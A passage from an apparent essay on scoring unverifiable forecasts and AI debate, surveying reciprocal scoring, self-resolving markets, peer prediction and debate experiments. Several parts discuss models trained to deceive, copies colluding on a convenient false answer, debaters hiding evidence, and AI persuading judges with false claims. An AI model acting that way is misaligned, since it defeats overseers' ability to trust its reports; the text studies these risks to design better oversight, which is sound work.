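On Lewis's or Hájek's view, a debate over whether the wetlands would have flooded has no right answer, however much the judge knows. The claim that the chance of a flood would have been 0.35 can still be true, so the debaters should argue about chances, which are what the mayor needs anyway. The same doubt applies to Holland's account, which assumes that the rejected treatment would have produced one definite result. A pupil's score in a course she didn't take may be as unsettled as the result of a coin toss that never happened. The average effect over many pupils still makes sense, because it can be an average of chances.

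By 2056 everyone will know which storms struck the coast, so the debaters could ask the narrower question of how the wetlands would have fared in those storms. If no storm in thirty years was strong enough to cross even a narrow belt, the city would very probably have stayed dry, whatever the chance of a flood was in 2026. This relies on two assumptions that nobody can check. The first is that a model correctly estimates how much of the belt would have been left when each storm hit. The second is that the storms would have been the same. Strictly, they would not, because weather is chaotic and any change on the ground eventually alters it. Engineers would call this second worry pedantic, and for this purpose they are probably right, as long as the change doesn't make storms more or less likely.

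### Worlds that a trainer can run again

All these difficulties arise because there is only one coast, with one history. In a simulation, a trainer can build the wall and run the thirty years a thousand times, then start again and restore the wetlands instead. This estimates the chance of flooding under each plan to within about 3 percentage points, and the trainer can score forecasts about either plan within hours.

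IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, used simulated worlds for this purpose in its FOCUS programme (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings). Forecasters predicted how things would have gone if some event had been different, and the organisers could check by changing the event and rerunning the simulation. To judge COVID-19 policies, Karger and colleagues later recruited forecasters who had excelled in exercises such as FOCUS. They also cite evidence that superforecasters were well calibrated about patterns of outcomes in simulations of complex social systems. That is a reason to prefer such people, but careful players can learn the fixed rules of a simulated world, whereas the rules of a coast with a rising sea may change.

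Language models are the one case where the real system can be run again, rather than a model of it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies counterfactual claims about how language models behave. In one of its cases, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explained a short program containing a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. Someone might claim that the parameter names caused the mistake. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters a and b and sampled again, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

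Karvonen and colleagues automated the whole process. A target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. An investigating model picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. An investigation costs about 1 to 2 dollars. The results are used to make claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. With 30 responses to each version of the prompt, chance can easily shift a measured rate by 10 points, so leaving out the cases in between makes the labels fairly reliable. Because the claims are about rates, Hájek's objection doesn't apply to them.

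Predicting the answers was harder than checking them. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. They then gave it three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions, but none of them improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but for one of the tools they explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the claims with a real effect. The predictor had to infer the cause from things appearing together, as the judge does when she looks at the records of the 200 cities.

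Training worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved substantially on new investigations, on prompts from a different source, and on a separate test with hints planted in the questions. The gains from earlier training of this kind had mostly been limited to one narrow setting. They cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. The new results give some reason to hope that training on counterfactuals that can be checked also improves predictions about similar ones, although a claim about an unbuilt sea wall is much less like the training questions than anything they tested.

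The method has a more direct use in a debate, because the debaters are language models. The judge can check what Bob would have said if he had been arguing for the other side, even though nobody can check what would have happened to the city under the other plan. She gives fresh copies of him the same evidence, assigns half to defend the wetlands and half to defend the wall, and asks each to estimate the chance of a flood behind the wetlands. If the copies defending the wetlands estimate 0.20 and the copies defending the wall estimate 0.50, Bob's estimate depends on the side he was assigned, and she should give it little weight. If both groups estimate 0.20, she has ruled out only that cause of error.

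## Scoring forecasters against other forecasters

Because the plan that the city rejects is never carried out, an organiser cannot use its outcome to reward a debater for an honest forecast. Karger and colleagues instead score forecasts against other people's forecasts, which an organiser can collect within days for either plan and any year.

### Predicting the other team

Karger and colleagues call their method reciprocal scoring. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records, splits them into two teams that cannot communicate, and gives both teams the same questions. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median.

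Suppose the true probability of a flood behind the wetlands is 0.35, and the organiser penalises each forecaster by the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median. If that median is also 0.35, a forecaster who says 0.35 gets no penalty. One who says 0.20 gets a penalty of 0.0225, which is also how much saying 0.20 instead of 0.35 would add to her average penalty under the Brier score. But if the median is 0.20, the forecaster who correctly says 0.35 gets the 0.0225 penalty.

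The method therefore needs some reason to expect the other team to be about right. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick, so they have no reason to pick the faces they like best. Karger and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing the other team carefully. If its members are accurate and looking for the truth, the best way to predict their answer is to look for the truth too.

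They illustrate the danger with three forecasters who have to predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three win a prize if their answers match, and otherwise nobody does. Each forecaster therefore does best by giving whatever answer the other two will give, so agreeing on zero is as stable as agreeing on 500 million.

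Now suppose that one of them, Anna, always does the work in good faith, and the other two know that someone in the contest does. Suppose also that everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer. Zero can no longer win, because Anna won't say it, so the answer reached by doing the work is the only stable one left. This still holds with a hundred forecasters, even if nobody knows which one is Anna. But if careful people all make the same mistake, Anna makes it too, and the others win by giving the same wrong answer.

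Karger and colleagues list other ways the contest could go wrong. Two friends on opposite teams could coordinate their answers, though the organiser can make this harder by hiding who is on which team. A forecaster could also ignore an article that she thinks the other team hasn't seen, because using it would move her away from their median. Large teams reduce this temptation. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent.

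### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would resolve within weeks. After exclusions, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. A random third competed to win prizes for the best Brier scores. Another third competed to come closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters. The rest entered a raffle in which accuracy made no difference.

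The table gives the median error in each group, measured in standard deviations from the average of the unscored group. Lower is better.

| Group | Error of the central estimate | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Unscored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Karger and colleagues chose the central estimate beforehand as their main measure. On that measure, the two scored groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both beat the unscored group. The two scored groups also spent about the same time on the survey. Reciprocal scoring did worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03) on the second measure, which adds up the squared distances from the true value of all five points in each person's range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This measure penalises an honest wide range and favours a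 narrow one, so this result is poor evidence that reciprocal scoring made people less accurate.

A more serious limitation is that the organisers scored the panel of superforecasters on the actual outcomes, so the participants were predicting people who were paid to predict those outcomes. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check. He considers this design closer to proxy scoring, in which a better estimate stands in for the truth, than to a contest between two equal teams. The experiment shows that people work about as hard to match an accurate panel as to match actual outcomes, but it does not show that a panel stays accurate when nobody can score it, as with forecasts of a flood in 2056.

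### Thirteen policies that nobody could test

The second study, in the summer of 2020, did not score the benchmark forecasts against outcomes. Two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They then predicted the number again, assuming the government immediately adopted one of eleven policies or one of two bundles of policies. This wording kept them from treating a mask mandate as a sign that many people were dying. They had two weeks, worked alone for the first four days, and could then discuss the questions within their own team.

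They expected the largest effect from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks for everyone and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent over 40,000 deaths in 2020. They expected the smallest effect from a $20 billion vaccine prize. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021.

Some of this agreement was easy to reach. The best bundle included the stay-at-home order, so any sensible team would rank the bundle above the order alone, and both teams could read the same published models. They could also make the same mistakes. The participants' median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the United States reported just under 379,000. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Two teams that both gave these forecasts would still have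 earned the full prize for matching each other.

Karger and colleagues could not check the effects of the policies directly, because the government never adopted them in that form. They compared the rankings with later research instead. A study of 114 areas in Europe found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from bottom. Other research supported their low ranking of contact tracing. But they had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states imposed. This may be right, but the same loose definitions also weaken the comparisons that favoured the forecasters.

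They also asked the forecasters, anonymously, whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven put the average gap between belief and report at 15 per cent.

### Hedging towards common opinion

A forecaster can have a reason to misreport even when everyone on the other team is honest. Lehmann's example is a game in which two players label the same picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx has a better chance of winning by typing "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

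The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose the city's coast is either high-risk or low-risk, and everyone starts out thinking the two equally likely. Each forecaster privately studies one piece of evidence that points the right way 80 per cent of the time. One forecaster's evidence points to high risk, so she believes 0.8. She expects another forecaster's evidence to point the same way with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. That forecaster will then say 0.8, and otherwise 0.2, so the expected answer is

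0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.61.

If the organiser pays her for closeness to that forecaster, her best report is 0.61, although she believes 0.8. Karger and colleagues prove that honest reporting is best in their model of the contest, but they assume that forecasters start with no opinion, which removes the pull towards common opinion.

A forecaster has less reason to hedge when the reference forecaster, whose forecast is used for scoring, knows more. The reference forecast is then a better proxy for the truth. If the reference forecaster has combined three independent pieces of evidence of the same quality, the best report is 0.70. With ten pieces, it is 0.78, close to the honest forecast of 0.8.

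### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, turn this observation into a market that needs no outcome.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and states a probability *q*.
2. After each forecast, a random draw closes the market with a small probability.
3. The last forecaster's probability, *r*, becomes the yardstick, because that person has seen the most.
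4. Each earlier forecaster receives r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)), where q₀ is the forecast just before hers.
5. The last *k* forecasters receive a fixed fee instead, because too few people came after them.

The payment in step 4 is the improvement in logarithmic score she would expect if the event had probability *r*. It has the form of a cross-entropy.

Step 5 is there because a forecaster can influence the people who follow her. Suppose the market stands at 0.5 and she has weak evidence that moves her to 0.6. She could say 0.9 instead, as if her evidence were strong. If only one more forecaster follows, with evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time, that forecaster believes her and ends up at 0.85 on average. She scores 0.26 by lying and only 0.02 by being honest. If ten such forecasters follow, their evidence outweighs hers and she loses 0.24 by lying.

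Srinivasan and colleagues prove how many later forecasters are enough to guarantee that a forecaster can expect the final number to be within 0.01 of her own belief. It takes 21 if everyone's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, and about 460 if it is right only 55 per cent of the time.

The proof assumes that the forecasters reason perfectly, care only about their average pay, and start from the same beliefs. It also assumes that each has some minimum amount of evidence, and that their pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. There are other equilibria, such as everyone repeating the opening number, but then nobody improves on the previous forecast and step 4 pays zero.

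Together, the assumptions about evidence imply that a long enough line of forecasters would become almost certain of the answer. That is plausible if the question is whether the ground along the shore is firm, because the answer is already fixed and each forecaster may know something about it. It is not plausible for a flood in the 2050s, because the forecasters' evidence concerns the state of the coast and not the storms to come. All the evidence available today might leave the chance at 0.35, however many people join the market. The mayor would do better to run such a market on whether her coast is high-risk.

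### What people have done under these rules

Srinivasan and colleagues have not tested their market on people, which they call the most important next step. Lehmann finds the evidence from tests of related methods "sparse and weak" and does not yet recommend any of them for science, policy or business. His main complaint is that most are too complicated for participants to understand, and people can't respond to an incentive they don't understand.

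The best-known of them is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, and pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted. Someone who holds an opinion usually expects it to be more common than other people do, so she expects to earn the most by reporting it. But the method needs a large group and answers from a fixed list, and, like the market, it has equilibria in which people lie.

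Most experiments on the truth serum have not tested its formula. Researchers instead told participants that honest answers would earn the most, and Lehmann finds that this statement reliably makes people more honest. In one study, people who had to hand over the money donated 44 per cent of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would donate 77 per cent. That figure fell to 47 per cent among people who believed honest answers would earn the most. A trainer can't count on such a promise having the same effect on a model.

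In a 2014 experiment on a related scheme, Gao and colleagues paid online workers over many rounds for reports that matched in certain ways, and showed them what each combination would earn. The workers understood the scheme and soon settled on false reports that paid more. A comparison group on fixed pay was more truthful. Telling the truth took no effort in this game, which helped the fixed-pay group. Lehmann notes that forecasting a complicated event is different. In a later experiment, people had to do extra work to learn about a hidden box of marbles. Those paid for predicting one another worked harder than those on fixed pay, but less hard than those whose pay depended on the truth.

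Choice-matching, another method in the review, links a question that nobody can check to one that can be checked soon. In Lehmann's example, a forecaster who doubts that fusion will supply much energy in 2100 answers that question and also forecasts whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Her pay depends partly on how accurate the 2030 forecasts are among everyone who gave the same answer for 2100. If she lied about 2100, her pay would depend partly on people whose 2030 forecasts she expects to be wrong.

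Because of the same link, Bob would score worse if he told the truth about the erosion of the belt by 2031 and lied about the flood, as he could when the judge checked only his consistency. He would share the erosion scores of people who really expect few floods. But this works only if the forecasters see the link between the questions. When researchers in Warsaw tried choice-matching with solar panels and reforestation, only 54 per cent of the people they surveyed saw the positive link that the method relied on, and 25 per cent thought the link was negative.

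Immediate payment helps even with some short-term questions. If a firm will pay a forecaster next quarter for predicting whether it will go bankrupt, she should always say that it will survive, because she collects nothing if it fails. Forecasts of large disasters have the same problem. Reciprocal scoring avoids it because forecasters collect their payment before anything happens.

In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues themselves recommend treating such scores cautiously, as a "silver standard". They suggest pairing every question that will take years to resolve with a reciprocal question, so that forecasters get feedback within days. Once the long-term questions resolve, the organiser can check whether the people who best predicted the other team's forecasts also best predicted the outcomes.

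### When the forecasters are copies of one model

A trainer could fill both teams cheaply with copies of a language model, but copies break the assumptions that make agreement informative.

Two copies of a model can agree without doing any work. If both would guess 0.20 after a glance at the question, their forecasts match as well as they would after a month of research. Among people, Anna's presence ruled this out because she was known to work in good faith. But if a model is lazy, all its copies are too, so no forecaster in the contest is known to work in good faith.

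Copies also share errors. The calculation with 50 people assumed that each had an independent chance of finding the obscure article. If one copy has a 10 per cent chance of finding it and all of them search in the same way, the chance that the other team misses it is close to 90 per cent, not 0.5 per cent. Adding copies also does little for accuracy. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, a hundred copies together are about as accurate as 1.7 independent forecasters. In a self-resolving market, the last copy has hardly more information than the first, so the incentives to hedge and exaggerate return.

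Copies also don't need to communicate to coordinate, because each can already predict very well what another will say. Reinforcement learning resembles the 2014 experiment, since it gives the players thousands of rounds to learn which reports are rewarded. They could settle on a false but convenient number without anyone intending it.

The trainer can reduce these problems by using models from different developers, although they will have learned from much of the same text. She can also give each copy different documents so that they have separate evidence, although they may still misread it in the same way. On questions that resolve, she can measure how often the copies are wrong together to judge how much to trust their agreement.

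### Peer prediction for language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trained and tested language models with rewards of this kind. Their method, peer prediction, measures how much one model's answer helps a third party predict another model's answer. Each model takes one of three roles.

1. Several participants answer the same question. One serves as the source and another as the target.
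2. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is.
3. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates again.
4. The source's reward is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.25 to 0.75, the source scores ln 3, or 1.10. If it misleads the expert into lowering the estimate to 0.10, the source scores −0.92. Every participant takes every role except the expert's, and the trainer adds up the scores. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium if all the models start with the same beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives higher scores. They prove a weaker version for models with differing beliefs, provided the group is large and varied.

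Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. They hid the known answers from the training process and used them only to measure accuracy. They first made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to restore its accuracy. Four copies of the model answered each question, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

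Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separated honest participants from deceptive ones. An ordinary AI judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction generally worked better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who couldn't solve the case alone has to rely on the witness, so an honest account helps far more, and a false one does far more harm, than it would with a juror who could.

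This is promising for debate, which also relies on a weak judge, but the results vary widely. In one set of pairings, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44 to 81 per cent of the questions, depending on the pairing. The highest figure came from an expert larger than the participants, against the general pattern. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models may start from more similar beliefs in scientific subjects. Forecasters who disagree about the distant future often do so because they start from different beliefs, so a thirty-year forecast may be more like a question in the humanities or general knowledge than one in mathematics.

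The method also depends on who else is answering. With four participants and an expert of 7 billion parameters, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but deception scored better once two of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honesty scored better until three of the four were deceptive, when results were mixed. Qiu and colleagues leave deliberate collusion as an open problem. They also trained on a fixed set of scored answers, so their models didn't have a long series of rounds to discover a shared lie that scores well.

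### A panel for the flood debate

A trainer could use such a benchmark in the flood debate by asking a panel of forecasters for the chance of a flood under each plan, then penalizing Alice and Bob for their distance from the panel's medians. She would have to decide whether the panel reads the debate. If it doesn't, a debater who has found a new and correct argument for 0.35 gains nothing by using it when the usual opinion is 0.20. If it does, Bob can earn his reward by persuading the panel that the chance is 0.20, just as he could by persuading the judge.

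The theory of self-resolving markets suggests a compromise. The panel could read the debate and then spend weeks gathering evidence that neither debater controls, so that one misleading speech would have little influence. This would be too slow and expensive for every debate, but the trainer could do it for a few chosen at random.

Lehmann also notes that advisers with a stake in the decision need different methods. Bob has such a stake, because he still wins when the judge chooses the wetlands. The penalty for moving away from the panel's median would have to outweigh that reward, and it would push him towards the truth only to the extent that the median was accurate.

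## What argument alone does to the accuracy of a forecast

A trainer may have no panel she trusts, no early sign worth measuring and no outcome she can wait for. The judge then has only the arguments, so a debate improves the judge's forecast only if hearing both sides moves it closer to the truth. Researchers can't yet test this on floods in the 2050s, but they can test it by having AI systems debate questions whose answers are now known.

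Few studies have tested what argument alone does to a forecast's accuracy, and most of those did not use the kind of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed. In the forecasting experiments, "debate" or "deliberation" usually means that several models show one another their forecasts and revise them. Nobody defends an assigned side, and no judge picks a winner. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022), an early proposal, did set rules for arguing over a probability. Participants propose a number and argue that it should be higher or lower, and the system flags behaviour that looks irrational. The paper's evaluation suggested that this could make participants more accurate.

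### Letting models read one another's forecasts

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems. Three models forecast each question separately, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of the three. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one model. The models also received background information taken from people's comments on Metaculus. In some groups all three models received the same information, and in others each received a different part.

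The table gives the average logarithmic loss, where lower is better.

| Group | Before | After | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models, separate information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, separate information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

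Only the first group gained more than chance could easily explain, and its gain was small. The typical probability it gave to the actual outcome rose from about 0.61 to 0.62. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a strict correction would raise the p-value from 0.017 to about 0.07. Copies of one model gained nothing, perhaps because they make the same mistakes.

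Schneider and Schramm expected the models to gain by pooling facts, so that groups whose members had different information would benefit most. But the background information had not significantly improved the accuracy of the forecasts before the models talked, so there may have been little worth pooling.

Asking a single model to argue with itself does no better. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 variations on a plain request for a probability, using four models and 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. Asking for a simulated debate lowered the Brier score by 0.003, well within chance. Telling the models to start from how often similar events had happened lowered it by 0.011 to 0.014, but this could also be luck, given how many variations they tried.

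Only two variations had a clear effect, and both made the forecasts worse. One told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from a probability and updating it with each piece of evidence. This instruction raised the Brier score by 0.030. The two variations also moved the forecasts furthest from 50 per cent, so the extra reasoning made the models more decisive but not more accurate.

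### Giving the forecasters something to tell one another

In the newest of these experiments, *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), Li, Tao and colleagues collected 375 resolved Polymarket questions, each with up to 30 documents gathered before the market resolved. Three copies of a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, forecast each question. In the main version, all three copies read the half of the documents that seemed most relevant, and the researchers divided the rest so that each copy had some that the others lacked. The copies then exchanged forecasts and reasons.

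| Method | Brier score | Share of questions right |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering once | 0.201 | 66.7% |
| Standard multi-model debate, same documents | 0.202 | 73.9% |
| Divided documents, no exchange | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Divided documents, exchange of numbers only | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| Divided documents, one exchange of reasons | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Divided documents, two exchanges of reasons | 0.196 | 75.7% |
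| Same documents for all, one exchange of reasons | 0.193 | 75.7% |

The standard debate put more forecasts on the right side of 50 per cent than one model answering once, but its probabilities were no better overall. Dividing the documents among copies of the model and having them exchange reasons once gave the best result. A second exchange removed most of that gain, and Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the copies drifting towards a consensus. The settings they chose did best in every comparison, but all the comparisons used the same 375 questions, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

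They explain the pattern with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the outcome, E the evidence that the forecasters hold, and T whatever they produce from that evidence by talking. Then

I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; E),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. However long the forecasters talk, the transcript cannot contain more information about the outcome than their evidence did. Talking can still help if it carries evidence from someone who has it to someone who doesn't, or if it helps a listener understand evidence she already had. A debate could help the judge in both ways, because she knows less than the debaters.

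But a trainer can't copy this design unchanged in a debate, because the forecasters in this experiment had no reason to hide anything from one another. If Bob alone has read a report that wetlands on a similar coast washed away, he wins more often by keeping quiet about it. Debate relies on an opponent who can bring up whatever a debater leaves out, so Alice needs access to Bob's documents.

### A text that held the answer

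Debate's clearest early success came from an experiment in which the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them experienced debaters, to argue about science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question about a story and two possible answers, one of them correct. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could end the debate at any time and then stated a probability for each answer. Her score was the logarithm of the probability she gave the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round.

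For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, the consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose the correct answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultations. The debates were about a third shorter, and the debaters showed the judge only 3.5 per cent of the story on average.

Quotations alone don't explain the difference, since consultants quoted slightly more per round than debaters did. But a consultant could leave out the passage that mattered. In 52 per cent of the consultations that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A dishonest debater faced an opponent who had read the same story and could quote that passage. If the opponent had no answer to a claim, the judge had some reason to believe it even without a quotation.

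When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate lost its advantage over consultation. Judges' verdicts were correct 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultation. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the people had, and often repeated passages it had already used.

Later experiments, reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), also suggest that access to the text matters. Debate between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that, without such a text, judges who heard a debate did not consistently beat judges who simply answered the question. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The best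 AI forecasters may meet that condition for questions about next month, but nobody knows whether they do for questions about 2056.

### What a debater can quote about the future

No text available today says whether the city will flood by 2056. Debaters can still quote evidence that bears on it:

- Base rates, such as the city's 140-year record with its one billion-dollar flood.
- Present facts, such as the soil survey or the width of the wetland belt.
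- Past cases, such as what happened to wetlands that other cities restored.

The judge can check every one of these, so a debater who invents a record will be caught. But none of them can settle the forecast the way a line from a story can settle a question about the story. Suppose the city's engineers finish their study and the debaters can quote it. The judge's forecast for the wetlands then moves from 0.35 to 0.5 if the coast is high-risk, or to 0.2 if it is low-risk. Her expected Brier loss falls from 0.2275 to 0.205. A decisive line from a story could reduce the loss of a judge who was undecided between two answers from 0.25 to almost zero.

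Debaters can also quote the same evidence accurately and reach different forecasts. Suppose the one great flood on record came 45 years ago. Bob says there was one flood in 140 years, which implies a 19 per cent chance of another over the next thirty. Alice says there was one in the last fifty, which implies 45 per cent. The judge has to decide which stretch of the record resembles the future. Past cases raise the same problem, because someone has to choose which coasts count as similar.

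This evidence is still worth having. The archive of Reddit posts helped most models in the HINDCAST test, and the divided documents helped in Li and colleagues' experiment. A judge who has seen the flood record will at least not start from a made-up number. But she must still decide how much weight the record deserves, and the guarantees about debate assume she decides correctly.

### Judges who already hold an opinion

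The judges in the story experiment had no prior view because they had never heard of the story, but a judge of climate policy probably has one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19 topics, such as how well home-made masks block viruses. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o, supplied with relevant sources, argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question both. In a comparison condition, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

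The share of correct judgments rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent across 448 sessions with a single adviser. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a session with one adviser. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, partly because a single adviser also helped them, and it could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues later added claims about climate change, and put the advantage of debate at 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

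Debate also made the judges less overconfident, though they were still more confident than their accuracy justified. Their confidence ratings had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a session with one adviser. Always saying 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

Carro and colleagues then tried debates without giving the debaters a text. They wrote pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated them in turns of at most 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent to 57.6 per cent, which is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who heard a single adviser did not improve.

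AI judges were less reliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that chance might explain. When copies of one model deliberated as a panel, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true when the panel contained different models. However, Rahman and colleagues had found that AI judges instructed to imitate particular people got 78.5 per cent right, more than the people did. The reliability of AI judges matters for training because a trainer who needs millions of verdicts will have to use them for most of those verdicts.

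Both experiments used only claims whose truth or falsity was already known, so a debater arguing for the truth could point to facts that supported it. The judge's starting assumptions may matter more for a distant forecast, as they did in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, where the two groups still disagreed widely after weeks of argument.

### Moving a judge and misleading her

AI systems are now very good at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than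 a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The advantage seems to come from volume. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who had by then been coached. Across the groups in these experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

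This shows that an AI system can move a judge about as well with false claims as with true ones. It doesn't show that judges end up further from the truth, because the participants were rating policy proposals, which have no correct score, and some of the AI systems made more accurate claims than the human persuaders. Each participant also heard only one side. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent can point out false claims. Debate made judges more accurate in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, while a single adviser did not.

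An opponent helps less if she lacks time to answer. If Bob makes 37 claims about the coast in one speech, Alice can't refute them all in a reply of ordinary length, and the judge may count the unanswered ones in his favour. Short turns, such as the 100 words that Carro and colleagues allowed, limit how many claims a debater can make. They don't help with a claim that nobody can refute today, such as Bob's statement that the belt will recover after each storm.

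None of these experiments had two debaters defend different probabilities before a judge who gave her own forecast before and after the debate. Researchers could run that experiment now on questions that resolve within months, though it could need more than a thousand questions to detect a 5-point difference between forecasts. It would show whether debate improves judges' forecasts about the near future, where they can use recent base rates and current news.

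## What a debate can do with a claim that stays unsettled

Alice's forecast for 2056 gives a 0.35 chance of a flood behind the wetlands, and Bob's gives 0.20. No experiment on short-term questions will show the judge which forecast is right. She has read the soil survey and the flood record, and neither debater has pointed her to a fact that decides between the two numbers, but the rules still require her to name a winner.

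### What training rewards when the judge has to choose

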